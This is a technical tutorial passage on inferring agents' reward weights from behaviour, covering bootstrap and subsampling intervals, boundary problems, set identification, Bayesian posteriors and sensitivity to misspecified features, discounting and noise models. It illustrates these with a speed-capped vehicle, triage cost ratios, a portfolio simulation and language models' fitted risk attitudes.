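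Observing the agent away from its limits removes the ambiguity they cause, but removing the ambiguity caused by reward shaping requires a second environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a rank test from earlier work on multiple experts to check whether two environments differ enough to do this. The analyst writes the basic shaping terms of both environments as the columns of one matrix. With n states, a rank of 2n-1 means that the only shaping term the environments share is a constant. For the 36-cell grid, the required rank is 71.

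A very simple pair of environments can pass. In their proof, the states form a line, and one action keeps the agent in place while the other moves it one state along. The second environment swaps the effects of the two actions. If no constraint were active in either environment, the behaviour of two softmax agents with the same reward, one in each environment, would reveal that reward up to a constant. The researchers suggest studying experts with different dynamics and different constraints next.

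Learning about a limit itself requires the opposite design, because the agent has to want to go past it. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) automates the search for such cases when the limit's location is unknown. Its algorithm keeps a statistical model of where the limit might lie and how uncertain each part of that estimate is. It then chooses start and goal states for which the next demonstration should reduce that uncertainty.

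The observer who saw the vehicle drive at 0.3 under a cap of 0.5 knows its risk weight but not whether it obeys caps. To find out, she could send it to an empty road where danger is a tenth of its usual level. With a weight of 0.7, the vehicle would drive there at 0.81 if it had no cap, so a speed of exactly 0.5 would show that the cap was limiting it.

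## How uncertain the weights are

An observer who infers a risk weight of 0.70 from ten noisy trips might have inferred 0.68 or 0.73 from ten others. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, estimates this variation without new trips. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (Horowitz, 2018) describes it as treating the data as if they were the whole population and drawing new samples from them.

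### Resampling the data

For inferred weights, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose the unit to resample, such as a case, a whole trajectory or an agent.
2. Draw as many units as the data contain, at random and with replacement, so that some units appear several times and others not at all.
3. Refit the weights to this new sample.
4. Normalise them in the same way as the original estimate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times and sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% interval.

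The estimated cost ratio was 4 for the softmax agent that diagnosed 62 of 100 patients at a 30% probability of illness and 38 of 100 at 10%. Resampling the patients within each group gives a 95% interval of about 2.7 to 6.7. If the procedure works, 95% of the intervals from repeated studies of this kind would contain the true ratio.

The analyst has to compute the ratio of the two costs within each resample, because the costs tend to rise and fall together. When the agent looks more consistent in a resample, both fitted costs go up and their ratio changes much less. The separate intervals run from about 0.34 to 1.62 for a false positive and from about 1.62 to 6.22 for a false negative. Dividing the ends of the second interval by the opposite ends of the first would give a range from 1 to 18, which is far too wide.

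The choice of what to resample can matter even more. Suppose an observer records ten trips with 100 speed readings each. The vehicle's speed varies between trips with a standard deviation of 0.03 but hardly changes within a trip. Resampling trips gives an interval of about ±0.02 around the weight. Resampling the 1,000 readings gives about ±0.002, because it treats each trip's 100 nearly identical readings as independent. It also scrambles the order of the readings, so a method that uses changes in speed from one moment to the next could not be fitted sensibly.

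Horowitz counts repeated observations of randomly chosen individuals as a random sample, with the individual as the unit. The right unit to resample depends on the claim. An analyst can resample one driver's trips to describe that driver, but has to resample drivers to describe drivers in general. Similarly, fifty answers from a language model to the same medical case show how random the model is on that case but give little information about other cases. An analyst who wants a cost ratio for triage in general should therefore resample cases and keep each case's answers together.

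### Simulating new choices

The parametric bootstrap replaces step 2 with a simulation. The analyst fits the weights, uses the fitted model to generate new choices in the same situations, and refits the weights to them. For the 200 patients, this means simulating diagnoses with probabilities of 62% and 38%. The interval is the same as before, because the two fitted weights reproduce both frequencies exactly.

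The two methods disagree when the model misses a pattern in the choices. For example, the triage nurse changed her threshold on nights when the hospital was full, so her decisions on any one night depend on the same shortage of beds. A fitted softmax model that leaves out the beds simulates each decision independently. Resampling whole nights keeps each night's decisions together and gives a more realistic interval for the fitted ratio, but that interval still does not account for the error from leaving the beds out of the model.

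Simulation is useful when the observer has only one trajectory and so has nothing to resample. Horowitz also describes a compromise, the residual bootstrap. It takes the model's predicted actions and adds to each one a residual, the gap between an observed action and its prediction, drawn at random from the data. This requires no assumption about the shape of the noise, but it assumes that the residuals are independent of each other and of the situation.

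### The capped vehicle

Suppose an observer records 50 trips by the vehicle with a speed cap of 0.25, and it drives at exactly 0.25 every time. Every bootstrap resample then contains 50 copies of the same speed. A solver that sets the cap's multiplier to zero returns w = 0.75 for every resample, so the bootstrap interval runs from 0.75 to 0.75. But any weight from 0 to 0.75 fits these trips, because the observer can't tell how much faster the vehicle would go without the cap.

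The parametric bootstrap gives the same answer, because a simulated vehicle with a weight of 0.75 also drives at 0.25. A solver that allows for the multiplier but picks the weight closest to a starting guess of 0.5 would return 0.5 every time, again with an interval of zero width. The bootstrap measures how much an estimate would change with new data of the same kind, not how many other weights fit the data equally well.

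A noisy sensor makes the mistake harder to notice. If its readings have a standard deviation of 0.02, the 50 trips give an interval from about 0.744 to 0.756. That looks like a precise measurement, whereas an interval of zero width would make most analysts suspicious.

### When a weight is at the edge of its permitted range

The bootstrap can also fail when the data do identify the weight. Andrews (2000), in *Inconsistency of the Bootstrap when a Parameter is on the Boundary*, proved this for a parameter whose true value lies at the edge of its permitted range. This applies to a risk weight if the analyst requires it to be non-negative and its true value is zero.

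Horowitz illustrates the problem using the average of normally distributed numbers. Suppose a vehicle's true weight on pedestrian risk is zero, and each of 100 trips gives an unbiased estimate of it with a standard deviation of 1. The analyst reports the average of these estimates if it is positive and zero otherwise. The average has a standard error of 0.1 and is equally likely to be positive or negative, so she would report exactly zero in about half of such studies.

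The bootstrap gives a different figure because it centres the resamples on the observed average instead of the true weight. A resampled average falls below zero 16% of the time if the observed average is 0.1, and 84% of the time if it is -0.1. Collecting 10,000 trips would not help, because the observed average would typically be ten times closer to zero and the spread of the resamples would be ten times smaller. An average one standard error above zero would still give 16%.

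Horowitz connects this to a theorem by Enno Mammen. For statistics that are essentially averages, the bootstrap works if and only if the statistic follows a bell curve in large samples. Maximum likelihood weights usually do, so the interval for the cost ratio was sound. The pedestrian weight does not, because half of its distribution is concentrated at exactly zero.

The resulting intervals can also contain the true value more often than intended. In the pedestrian example, the percentile interval excludes the true value of zero only when the average is at least about two standard errors above it, so its coverage is 97.5% instead of 95%. *Asymptotic coverage probabilities of bootstrap percentile confidence intervals for constrained parameters* (Wang, Marriott and Li, 2017) shows that coverage near a boundary can exceed the intended level in one-sample problems and can be either too high or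 too low in two-sample problems. Comparing two agents' weights, under the assumption that one agent is at least as cautious as the other, is a two-sample problem.

An analyst can look for signs of this failure in the bootstrap estimates. Cavaliere, Fanelli and Georgiev (2025), in *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests*, compare the distribution of these estimates with a bell curve, for example by measuring the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A large gap suggests that the usual intervals are unreliable. The test uses the same critical values in many applications, and in large samples it does not bias the intervals computed after the estimates pass. This holds only if the number of resamples is not too large relative to the amount of data.

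The test can detect a spike at zero, but it would miss the problem with the capped vehicle and the noisy sensor because those bootstrap estimates follow a bell curve around 0.75.

### Smaller samples

Subsampling, which Dimitris Politis and Joseph Romano proposed in 1994, can be used where the standard bootstrap fails because a weight lies at the boundary of its allowed range. The analyst draws samples much smaller than the original, without replacement, so each one is itself a sample from the population.

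Suppose she has 10,000 trips and the average is 0.01, one standard error above zero. A subsample of 100 trips has a standard error of 0.1, so 0.01 is only a tenth of a standard error above zero. About 46% of the subsamples give an estimate of zero, close to the true 50%, whereas 16% of the full-size resamples did. She then divides the spread of the subsample estimates by ten, because an estimate from 10,000 trips varies a tenth as much as one from 100.

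Drawing the smaller samples with replacement also works in this example. With either version, the sample size is hard to choose. If the samples are too large, most of the original error remains, and if they are too small, they show how the estimator behaves with hardly any data. *Towards a General Large Sample Theory for Regularized Estimators* (2017) derives what is apparently the first rule for choosing the size from the data in Andrews's boundary problem.

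No choice of size helps with the capped vehicle, since every subsample contains only speeds of 0.25.

### Intervals for a range of weights

When many weights fit, the analyst can estimate the lowest and highest of them and ask how uncertain those two numbers are. For the capped vehicle, the ends are 0 and 0.75 if she knows exactly how dangerous each speed is. Suppose instead that danger is d·v²/2 and she has to estimate d from crash records. The vehicle stays at the cap of 0.25 as long as going faster would save at least as much weighted delay as it adds in weighted danger:

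0.25·d·w ≤ 0.75·(1-w), or w ≤ 3/(3+d).

If d is 1, the upper end is 0.75 as before. The sampling error in d now carries over to that end.

Cho and Russell (2019), in *Simple Inference on Functionals of Set-Identified Parameters Defined by Linear Moments*, bootstrap the two ends of the range. They minimise the quantity of interest over all parameter values that fit the data to find the lower end, and maximise it to find the upper end. They repeat both steps on every resample and widen the range to account for the variation. If d varies between about 0.8 and 1.2 across resamples of the crash records, the upper end varies between about 0.79 and 0.71, and the analyst would report a range from 0 to roughly 0.79. Most of that width comes from the cap, and more crash records would lower the upper end by only 0.04.

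The method is fast, but it mainly requires each optimisation to have a unique solution and unique Lagrange multipliers. This condition can fail when two observations impose the same upper bound. The upper end is then the smaller of two noisy numbers, and which one is smaller changes from resample to resample. Andrews and Han (2008), in *Invalidity of the Bootstrap and the m Out of n Bootstrap*, showed that resampling can be invalid for the ends of a range defined by inequalities, even when the resamples are smaller than the original sample.

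*Inference on Linear Programs via Feasibility Testing* (Budanova and Mbakop, 2026) gives a method that does not need the uniqueness condition. For each candidate value of an end of the interval, the method tests whether a set of estimated inequalities has any solution, and it keeps the candidates that the test does not reject. It requires only that the true end be finite and that the estimates meet regularity conditions. Existing tests, used directly, can be so weak that the interval never shrinks, however much data the analyst collects. Budanova and Mbakop therefore add estimated bounds on the unknowns in the inequalities, which makes the excess width shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

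One example is close to inverse reinforcement learning. A firm decides each period whether to operate in a market, and more than one set of payoffs could explain its choices. Economists usually settle on one set by making an extra assumption, such as that the firm would recover nothing by closing down. Predictions about new policies can be sensitive to that assumption. A weaker assumption about the signs of the payoffs leaves a range of possible payoffs, and the method gives an interval for each prediction that accounts for both this range and sampling error.

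All these guarantees apply to large samples. *Simultaneous Frequentist Calibration of Confidence Regions for Multiple Functionals* (Batlle, Patil and colleagues, 2025) constructs regions whose coverage holds for samples of any size and for every parameter value that the constraints permit, including those at the boundary. The regions also cover several quantities at once, which matters for a list of weights because five independent 95% intervals are all correct only 77% of the time. The method requires a stricter model, in which the data are a known linear function of the unknowns plus noise with a known distribution. Inverse KKT does not meet that condition when the recordings are noisy.

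### Coverage in a simulated portfolio problem

An analyst who simulates agents with known weights can count how often the intervals contain the true weights. Cha, Pham and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data* for investors who divide their money among ten assets. Each investor had a weight on risk, a sensitivity to transaction costs, and a penalty on carbon-intensive assets, called the ESG (environmental, social and governance) penalty. They simulated ten types of investor and two market shocks, a 30% rise in volatility and a 20% rise in transaction costs. The intervals came from a parametric bootstrap with 500 resamples and should have contained the true values 95% of the time.

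| Parameter | Coverage, volatility shock | Coverage, cost shock | Median interval length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESG penalty | 73% | 71% | 1.06 |
| Risk aversion | 39% | 32% | 5.90 |
| Transaction cost | 32% | 35% | 0 |

The intervals for risk aversion usually missed the true value, even though a typical interval covered more than half of the 1 to 10 range in which the true values lay. The likely reason is bias, because a percentile interval shows an estimate's spread but not its bias. In a related simulation by Cha and colleagues, the estimates were 4.3 too high on average. They attribute the overestimates for the most cautious investors to the difficulty of distinguishing extreme risk aversion from a portfolio at a corner of the permitted set.

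More than half of the intervals for transaction cost had zero width. Cha and colleagues do not explain why, but their other figures suggest that the method almost always estimated this cost as zero. The true costs were 0, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, which average 0.225, so an estimator that always returned zero would have an average error of about -0.225. The average error in the related simulation was close to that, at -0.26.

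The results for individual types fit this explanation, because an interval from 0 to 0 contains the true transaction cost only when that cost is zero. Two of the types that Cha and colleagues call conservative had true costs of about zero, and coverage for them was between 91% and 100%. For one of the ESG-oriented types, whose true cost was at least 0.1, coverage was 0% under both shocks.

Cha and colleagues nevertheless call transaction costs highly identifiable. They base this on the related simulation, where an ordinary bootstrap with 200 resamples gave 100% coverage for transaction cost and 0% for the other two parameters. The 100% figure is hard to reconcile with the coverage of about a third in the larger exercise, and the average error of -0.26 makes the lower figure more believable.

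### Zero-width intervals for language models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked 20 language models to choose between pairs of gambles and fitted a four-parameter decision model to each one's choices. The first parameter, σ, describes the language model's attitude to risk, where 1 is neutral, lower values are risk-averse and higher values are risk-seeking. The second describes how the language model distorts probabilities. The other two measure its decisiveness, one for gambles over gains and one for gambles over losses.

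Decisiveness is the reciprocal of the softmax noise parameter, so it is not a risk weight. Ge and colleagues computed 95% intervals from 1,000 parametric resamples, and many of the intervals for decisiveness have zero width. When GPT-5.1 read explicit descriptions of the gambles, both of its decisiveness intervals ran from 1,000 to 1,000.

This value is the upper bound that Ge and colleagues set for the optimiser. If a language model or any other agent picks the same gamble from a pair every time, its estimate can rise until it reaches the bound. The simulated choices then repeat the original ones, and each refit ends at the bound again.

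The bound does not account for all the collapsed intervals. DeepSeek-R1's were 832 to 832 for gains and 711 to 711 for losses, and Claude Haiku 4.5's were 221 to 221 and 244 to 244. The permitted range was 0.01 to 1,000, so none of these values is at an edge, and Ge and colleagues do not explain them. The optimiser could return the same number every time if each refit started at the original estimate and the quality of the fit barely changed near it, but their description does not confirm this.

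The intervals for σ have a different fault. GPT-5.1's estimate was 0.87 (mildly risk-averse), but its interval ran from 1.28 to 1.35 (entirely risk-seeking), so the refits must have converged to a different solution. Ge and colleagues also fitted an alternative version of their model to the same choices, which gave a σ of 1.33 and fit almost as well. GPT-5.1's choices are therefore compatible with both risk aversion and risk seeking, but the interval is only 0.07 wide and covers only risk-seeking values.

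The experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, each framed once as gains and once as losses, so many different parameter values could predict the same choices. For the human participants, who were less consistent, the interval for σ ran from 0.32 to 3.59, which more realistically reflects how little three pairs can determine. Every simulated dataset used the same pairs, so the intervals also leave out any variation that other gambles would have produced. Ge and colleagues warn that their parameters have identifiability and boundary problems, and they recommend relying on broad comparisons instead of exact values.

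### Posterior distributions and chosen confidence levels

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses her beliefs about the weights before she sees the data. She multiplies it by the likelihood of the observed choices to get a posterior distribution. For the capped vehicle, a speed of 0.25 is equally likely under every weight from 0 to 0.75 and impossible under any higher weight. If her prior is uniform between 0 and 1, her posterior is uniform between 0 and 0.75, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.73.

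This interval has a clear advantage over the bootstrap because it does not collapse. But within the range that fits, the posterior has the same shape as the prior. A uniform prior gives an average weight of 0.375, while a prior that rises in proportion to w gives 0.5, and observing more trips under the same cap would never bring the two averages closer. An analyst who reports only the average therefore reports a result of her choice of prior and omits the width that made the posterior informative.

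Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar criticism of Bayesian methods for learning constraints. These methods compute a distribution over possible constraints and return its mean, with no guarantee that it is as strict as the true constraint. Their own method lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 90%, and aims to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

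In the driving example, the unknown quantity is the fraction of people who would judge a manoeuvre safe. A neural network compares the manoeuvre with the expert demonstrations and outputs a beta distribution for this fraction. The method then uses a low percentile of the distribution instead of the mean. With beta parameters of 9 and 1, the mean is 0.90, but at 90% confidence the method uses the 10th percentile, which is 0.77. With ten times as much evidence, the parameters are 90 and 10, the mean is still 0.90, and the 10th percentile rises to 0.86. The constraint is therefore strict at first and loosens as demonstrations accumulate.

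The user can also use this to decide when to stop collecting data. If the best policy under the learned constraint earns less than the target reward, the user gathers more demonstrations until the policy reaches it. The confidence level is only as reliable as the beta distribution behind it, which the network learns from the same demonstrations.

The method deliberately errs on the side of caution, because forbidding a safe manoeuvre usually does less harm than permitting a dangerous one. An engineer could be similarly cautious with the capped vehicle. Before removing the cap, she would assume the lowest weight that fits the trips, which is 0, and plan for the vehicle to drive at full speed.

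## Testing whether the weights survive a change of assumptions

A bootstrap interval shows how much the weights would vary with new data if the analyst has the right features, constraints and model of how the agent chooses. If one of these is wrong, more data only narrows the interval around the wrong weight. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when an agent does not follow the assumed model of choice, the fitted reward is still well defined but may not be the agent's own. In a sensitivity test, the analyst checks for such errors by changing one assumption or input at a time and measuring how far the weights move.

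### A concern that the analyst left out

Suppose the vehicle also minds using fuel, and that fuel use, like danger, grows with the square of its speed. It minimises

0.3(1-v)²/2 + 0.4v²/2 + 0.3v²/2,

where the three terms are delay, danger and fuel. Its best speed is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3) = 0.3. An analyst with only delay and danger on her list sees that speed and infers a risk weight of 0.7, as before. But the vehicle's weights on danger and delay are in the ratio 4 to 3, which is a risk weight of 0.57.

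If the weights on delay, danger and fuel are a, b and c, the analyst infers a danger-to-delay ratio of (b+c)/a instead of b/a. The error is c/a, which is 1 here, so the inferred ratio is 2.33 instead of 1.33.

If speeds vary by 0.03 between trips, ten trips give an interval from about 0.68 to 0.72 and 1,000 trips give one from 0.698 to 0.702, neither of which contains 0.57. The error doesn't show up in the residuals, because a vehicle that had a risk weight of 0.7 and gave fuel no weight would drive in exactly the same way.

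If the analyst adds fuel to the list of things the agent may care about, the estimated risk weight becomes a range. Danger and fuel use rise together on this road, so any risk weight from 0 to 0.7 fits the observed behaviour. The analyst can still work out how large the fuel weight would have to be to overturn a conclusion. For example, danger has a larger weight than delay unless the fuel weight is at least 1.33 times the delay weight, which she may have good reason to rule out.

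A trip on ice provides better evidence. Ice triples the danger but doesn't change fuel use, so the vehicle slows to 0.3/(0.3 + 1.2 + 0.3) = 0.167. The analyst's two-feature model predicts 0.125. If she refits it to the icy trips alone, the risk weight falls from 0.7 to 0.625. If she adds fuel to the model and fits it to trips on both roads, she recovers the true ratio of 3 to 4 to 3.

She can't conclude from the failed prediction that fuel is the missing concern, because a vehicle with a risk weight of 0.7 that believes ice multiplies danger by only 2.1 would also drive at 0.167.

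*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes the same weakness in robots that learn from people. A robot that tracks its uncertainty about a person's goal compares candidate goals with each other but does not check whether any of them is right. The paper proposes that the robot also measure how well its candidates explain what the person does, and use that to decide how to act on the person's input. Chan and colleagues offer a goodness-of-fit score for a similar purpose in inverse linear optimisation. Such checks would detect the missing fuel cost only if the data included both roads.

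### Seven tests

| What the analyst does | What she measures | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Simulates an agent with known weights and tries to recover them | Gap between true and recovered weights | The method or the data cannot determine the weights, even if every assumption is right |
| Adds or drops a feature | Change in the other weights | One weight has absorbed another concern, or the data cannot separate the two |
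| Moves or removes a constraint | Change in the weights | The analyst has confused a limit with a preference |
| Changes the noise model, planning horizon or discount factor | Change in the ratios of weights | The result depends on an assumption about how the agent decides |
| Perturbs the measured inputs | Change in the weights for a given error | The measurements are too poor to support the result |
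| Refits on part of the data | Difference between parts, beyond sampling error | The agent or its circumstances changed |
| Predicts choices in a new setting | Prediction error | The weights fit the old setting but do not describe the agent's priorities |

The size of change that counts as a failure depends on how the weight will be used. If the analyst's measure of danger is 20% too low or too high, the risk weight of 0.70 should have been 0.65 or 0.74. That difference hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the weight is above 0.5.

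A small change to an assumed constraint can matter far more. For a vehicle that drives at 0.30, lowering the assumed speed limit from 0.31 to 0.30 widens the inferred risk weight from exactly 0.7 to anything between 0 and 0.7. The assumed list of options can be tested the same way. A driver who takes a 15-minute road with no dangerous crossings, when a 12-minute road has one, seems to value avoiding a crossing at three minutes or more. If roadworks had closed every other route, her trip would be no evidence of how she values avoiding crossings.

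### Simulated agents with known weights

Bečanović and colleagues applied the first test to their method for arm movements, which searches for the weights and a predicted trajectory together. They generated one optimal reaching movement from known weights and added noise of 0.1 to 10 degrees to each of the arm's two joints, in 121 combinations. They then fitted the weights from a random starting guess.

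The error in the recovered movement grew in proportion to the noise, with a median of 2.4 degrees. The recovered weights were usually close to the true ones, but at a few noise levels they were clearly wrong even though the movement still matched. Bečanović and colleagues attribute this to features that rise and fall together, such as joint velocity and jerk, because changing the balance between them barely alters the movement. Each fit used a single movement, and they expect using several would help.

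This test varied only the noise. The simulated arm minimised a combination of the same five costs that the method was fitting, so the results don't show what happens when the method assumes the wrong costs. Bečanović and colleagues cite earlier studies in which inverse KKT was not robust to modelling errors, and one in which it produced large errors at only 0.1 degrees of noise, but they did not test their own method against modelling errors. An analyst can test for this by simulating an agent with an extra concern and fitting a model that omits it. For the vehicle, the fitted risk weight would be 0.70 when the true weight is 0.57.

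### Where the recording starts and stops

Recordings often cover only part of what an agent did, and this can bias the weights even if every measurement is exact. The vehicle that started from rest, with a penalty on harsh acceleration, and reached speeds of 0.18 and then 0.24 had a risk weight of 0.7 and an acceleration weight of 1. If an observer knows the acceleration weight but records only the first speed and treats the trip as ending there, her equation is 0.18 - (1-w) + 0.18 = 0, which gives w = 0.64. The vehicle accelerated partly to reduce the acceleration needed in the next step, but she attributes this to a lower risk weight.

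*Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect in a simulated linear system with two state variables, one control and 100 time steps. Inverse KKT and similar methods needed 25 steps to find the right weights when the recording began at step 1, and 60 when it began at step 3. The system was settling quickly, so its first few steps contained most of the information.

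When recordings began at step 6, 54 or 84, the methods settled on weights of 0.018 and -0.382 for the two state variables and 0.924 for the control. The true weights were 0.507, 0.845 and 0.169, so even the sign of the second was wrong. An analyst who saw the estimates stop changing as data accumulated would have had false confidence in them. The methods gave the right weights only once the recording reached the end of the trajectory.

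Jin and colleagues correct this by adding one unknown per state variable to account for whatever happens after the recording stops. In the same system, their method found the right weights after about 20 steps wherever the recording began. The recording is long enough once the table of equations reaches rank r+n-1, where r is the number of features and n is the number of state variables. If the feature list lacks one that matters, the rank will probably rise to r+n, and then no weights fit. Noise can also raise the rank, so a rise to r+n clearly indicates a missing feature only when the data are clean.

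Another test covered the opposite mistake, including features that the agent ignores. A simulated two-joint robot arm minimised its squared joint torques over 2,000 steps. Adding four irrelevant features to the list raised the average recording needed from 101 steps to 414, and the error in the weights from 0.0017 to 0.0032. Leaving out a relevant feature did far more damage in the fuel example. But the noise in the robot test was tiny, and a longer list makes it more likely that two different combinations of features explain the same behaviour. In that case, no length of recording gives the required rank.

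Refitting on early and late data can also reveal an agent that is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling people's mistakes assumes that their policy stays fixed. A new driver may go slowly because she doesn't know the road, and a single fit to all her trips would count some of that as caution. If the risk weight fitted to her second month is much lower than the one fitted to her first, the change is probably in her skill, though it could be in her priorities.

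### Information missing from the records

Hospital records may leave out something the doctor knew. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine doctors who give Treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B to everyone else. If a quarter of patients have low blood pressure but the records omit blood pressure, an analyst may conclude that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

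Benac and colleagues ask how much missing information would be needed to explain every choice as close to optimal. They first fit one reward to all the patients' records. Then they hold that reward fixed and add adjustments to it for each patient, with a penalty that keeps the adjustments few and small. They use the average size of these adjustments to measure how much information may be missing.

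Researchers checked the measure on simulated navigation tasks in which hidden facts determined whether the agent went left or right. The average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden fact governed one turn, 1.1 when one fact governed two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts governed them. The adjustment therefore grew with the amount of hidden information rather than the number of decisions affected. In a simulated course of chemotherapy, it rose from 0.54 to 0.91 and then 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's condition.

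On real intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure, the ordinary fit used all the recorded variables and matched 63% of the clinicians' actions. The adjustments raised this to 89%, and their average size was 5.6. When the method was given only the time, the average size rose to 13.7. Adding variables that predict little about treatment left it almost unchanged at 13.6, which suggests that the measure depends on how informative the variables are, not on how many there are.

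The method assumes that the clinicians chose well, so it would also count their mistakes and differences in their priorities as missing information. A large adjustment is a reason to distrust a single set of weights, but it does not show how to correct them. Benac and colleagues compare their approach with tests in economics of how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to overturn a regression result. The calculation that fuel would need 1.33 times the weight of delay is a simple test of this kind.

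### Wrong noise, wrong patience and wrong odds

In the diagnosis example, a wrong value for the softmax noise parameter β left the ratio of the costs unchanged. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proved that such an error never changes how the inferred reward ranks policies. The proof doesn't cover an agent whose mistakes follow a different pattern from softmax.

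The discount factor matters more when the harm comes later than the benefit. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a gain of 1 now and avoiding a harm ten periods later. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.90 infers that the harm has a weight of 1/0.90¹⁰ = 2.87. With 0.91 she infers 2.57, and with 0.95, 1.67. The weight changes smoothly, so she can report it for a range of plausible discount factors.

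This reassurance depends on having a short list of features. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study rewards that can take any form. They measure the distance between two rewards by how differently the rewards rank all policies. A distance of 0 means the same ranking, 1 means the opposite ranking, and most pairs of unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, the standard models of behaviour cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true reward.

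Suppose an agent can travel from A to C directly or through B, and the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.90 when the true value is 0.89. If a reward fits the agent's behaviour, it will fit equally well after adding 900 for moving from A to B and subtracting 1,000 for moving from B to C, because these shaping terms cancel at 0.90. At 0.89 they add 10 to the value of the detour, which could reverse the agent's preference. Scaling up both terms would increase the error.

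A mistake about probabilities has the same effect. If the analyst thinks an action leads to an accident 10% of the time, a penalty of 900 for an accident and a bonus of 100 for avoiding one cancel out. If the true figure is 11%, they amount to an average penalty of 10.

Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model, including softmax, can guarantee a good answer if the observed choice probabilities are even slightly wrong. An agent that chooses one option 50.1% of the time has the opposite preference from one that chooses it 49.9% of the time, and a small error can make one look like the other. Ruling out very small rewards does not solve this, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping terms that have no effect on behaviour.

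These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to break the guarantee. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid the problem, as long as the true reward is still among them. Allowing only delay and danger in the reward rules out a bonus of 900 and a penalty of 1,000 that cancel, but it also rules out any reward that depends on fuel.

### When a small error in the model does little harm

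Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by assuming that the data determine the weights uniquely. They start with a negative result for continuous actions. For any set of recorded actions, there is a hypothetical agent that behaves almost exactly as the analyst's model predicts and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones. Yet the squared error between its true weights and the inferred ones is more than half the largest possible.

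The proof alters the agent's probabilities at exactly the actions in the data. In the example given, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and a bias multiplies the relative probability of a tiny interval around the one recorded choice by a billion. Real biases, such as impatience, do not depend on which actions an analyst recorded.

Their positive result requires the agent's choice probabilities and the analyst's model to be strongly log-concave in the weights. Roughly, once an option has become less attractive as a weight increases, it must not become attractive again as the weight increases further. Under this condition,

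expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/k) × D,

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's choice probabilities are from the agent's, averaged over the situations the agent meets. The constant k measures how sharply the likelihood curves as the weights change. Halving D halves the bound. If two features rise almost together, k is close to zero and the bound allows large errors.

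Hong and colleagues also bound D for an agent whose discount factor differs from the assumed one, in proportion to the difference. The bound can be so loose that it rules out almost nothing. For example, with five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, it allows a divergence of about 9.

Their experiments are more encouraging than this figure. In three gridworlds, they simulated agents that were impatient and agents that underestimated the role of chance. They simulated agents with other biases in Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. In each case, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the agent's behaviour got closer to the model. They then collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The model's estimate of where these players were trying to land improved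 steadily as they made the model more like the players. Each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, so none tested whether one weight can absorb the effect of another.

Skalse and Abate object that two rewards can have similar parameters and still rank policies in opposite ways, that real data seldom determine a unique reward, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish how often log-concavity holds. The theorems do not contradict each other, because the cancelling bonus and penalty exist only if the data leave several rewards possible, and Hong and colleagues exclude that case from the start. Their result is the more relevant one for an analyst with a few features that pass the rank test, but it offers little assurance to someone fitting a neural network as the reward.

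The kind of bias may matter more than its exact size. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that inference was very poor when the analyst assumed softmax choice but the agent was actually short-sighted. An analyst who allowed for short-sightedness but got its degree wrong often did much better. It therefore makes sense to try several models of behaviour before fine-tuning the parameters of any one.

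Predictions in new settings can succeed even if some ambiguity about the reward remains. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a 2022 proof that observing an agent in environments with sufficiently different dynamics can guarantee this. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a similar guarantee to a person who is slightly mistaken about the goal. The learned reward then transfers about as well as the person's own behaviour would, apart from estimation error. This requires one slightly wrong reward to explain the person's behaviour in every environment, which may not be true of a driver who misjudges danger only on ice.

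### Mistakes and compromise weights

If some of the agent's choices were mistakes, a method that tries to make every choice look optimal returns what *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (Kitaoka, 2026) calls compromise weights.

The clinic that divides up to 10 hours between screening and follow-up calls, with at most 6 hours of screening and 8 of calls, shows how this happens. Suppose it values an hour of screening three times as much as an hour of calls. For nine weeks it chooses 6 hours of screening and 4 of calls, which is optimal for any ratio of screening weight to call weight of 1 or more. In the tenth week, a scheduling error produces 2 hours of screening and 8 of calls. Both plans are optimal only if the weights are equal, so minimising the suboptimality loss gives a ratio of exactly 1 instead of 3. Refitting without each week in turn would show that this estimate depends on the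 tenth week.

Kitaoka proposes looking for weights whose best action is at least as good as the agent's on every feature. The loss for a set of weights is

(best score among all actions) - (best score among actions at least as good as the agent's on every feature).

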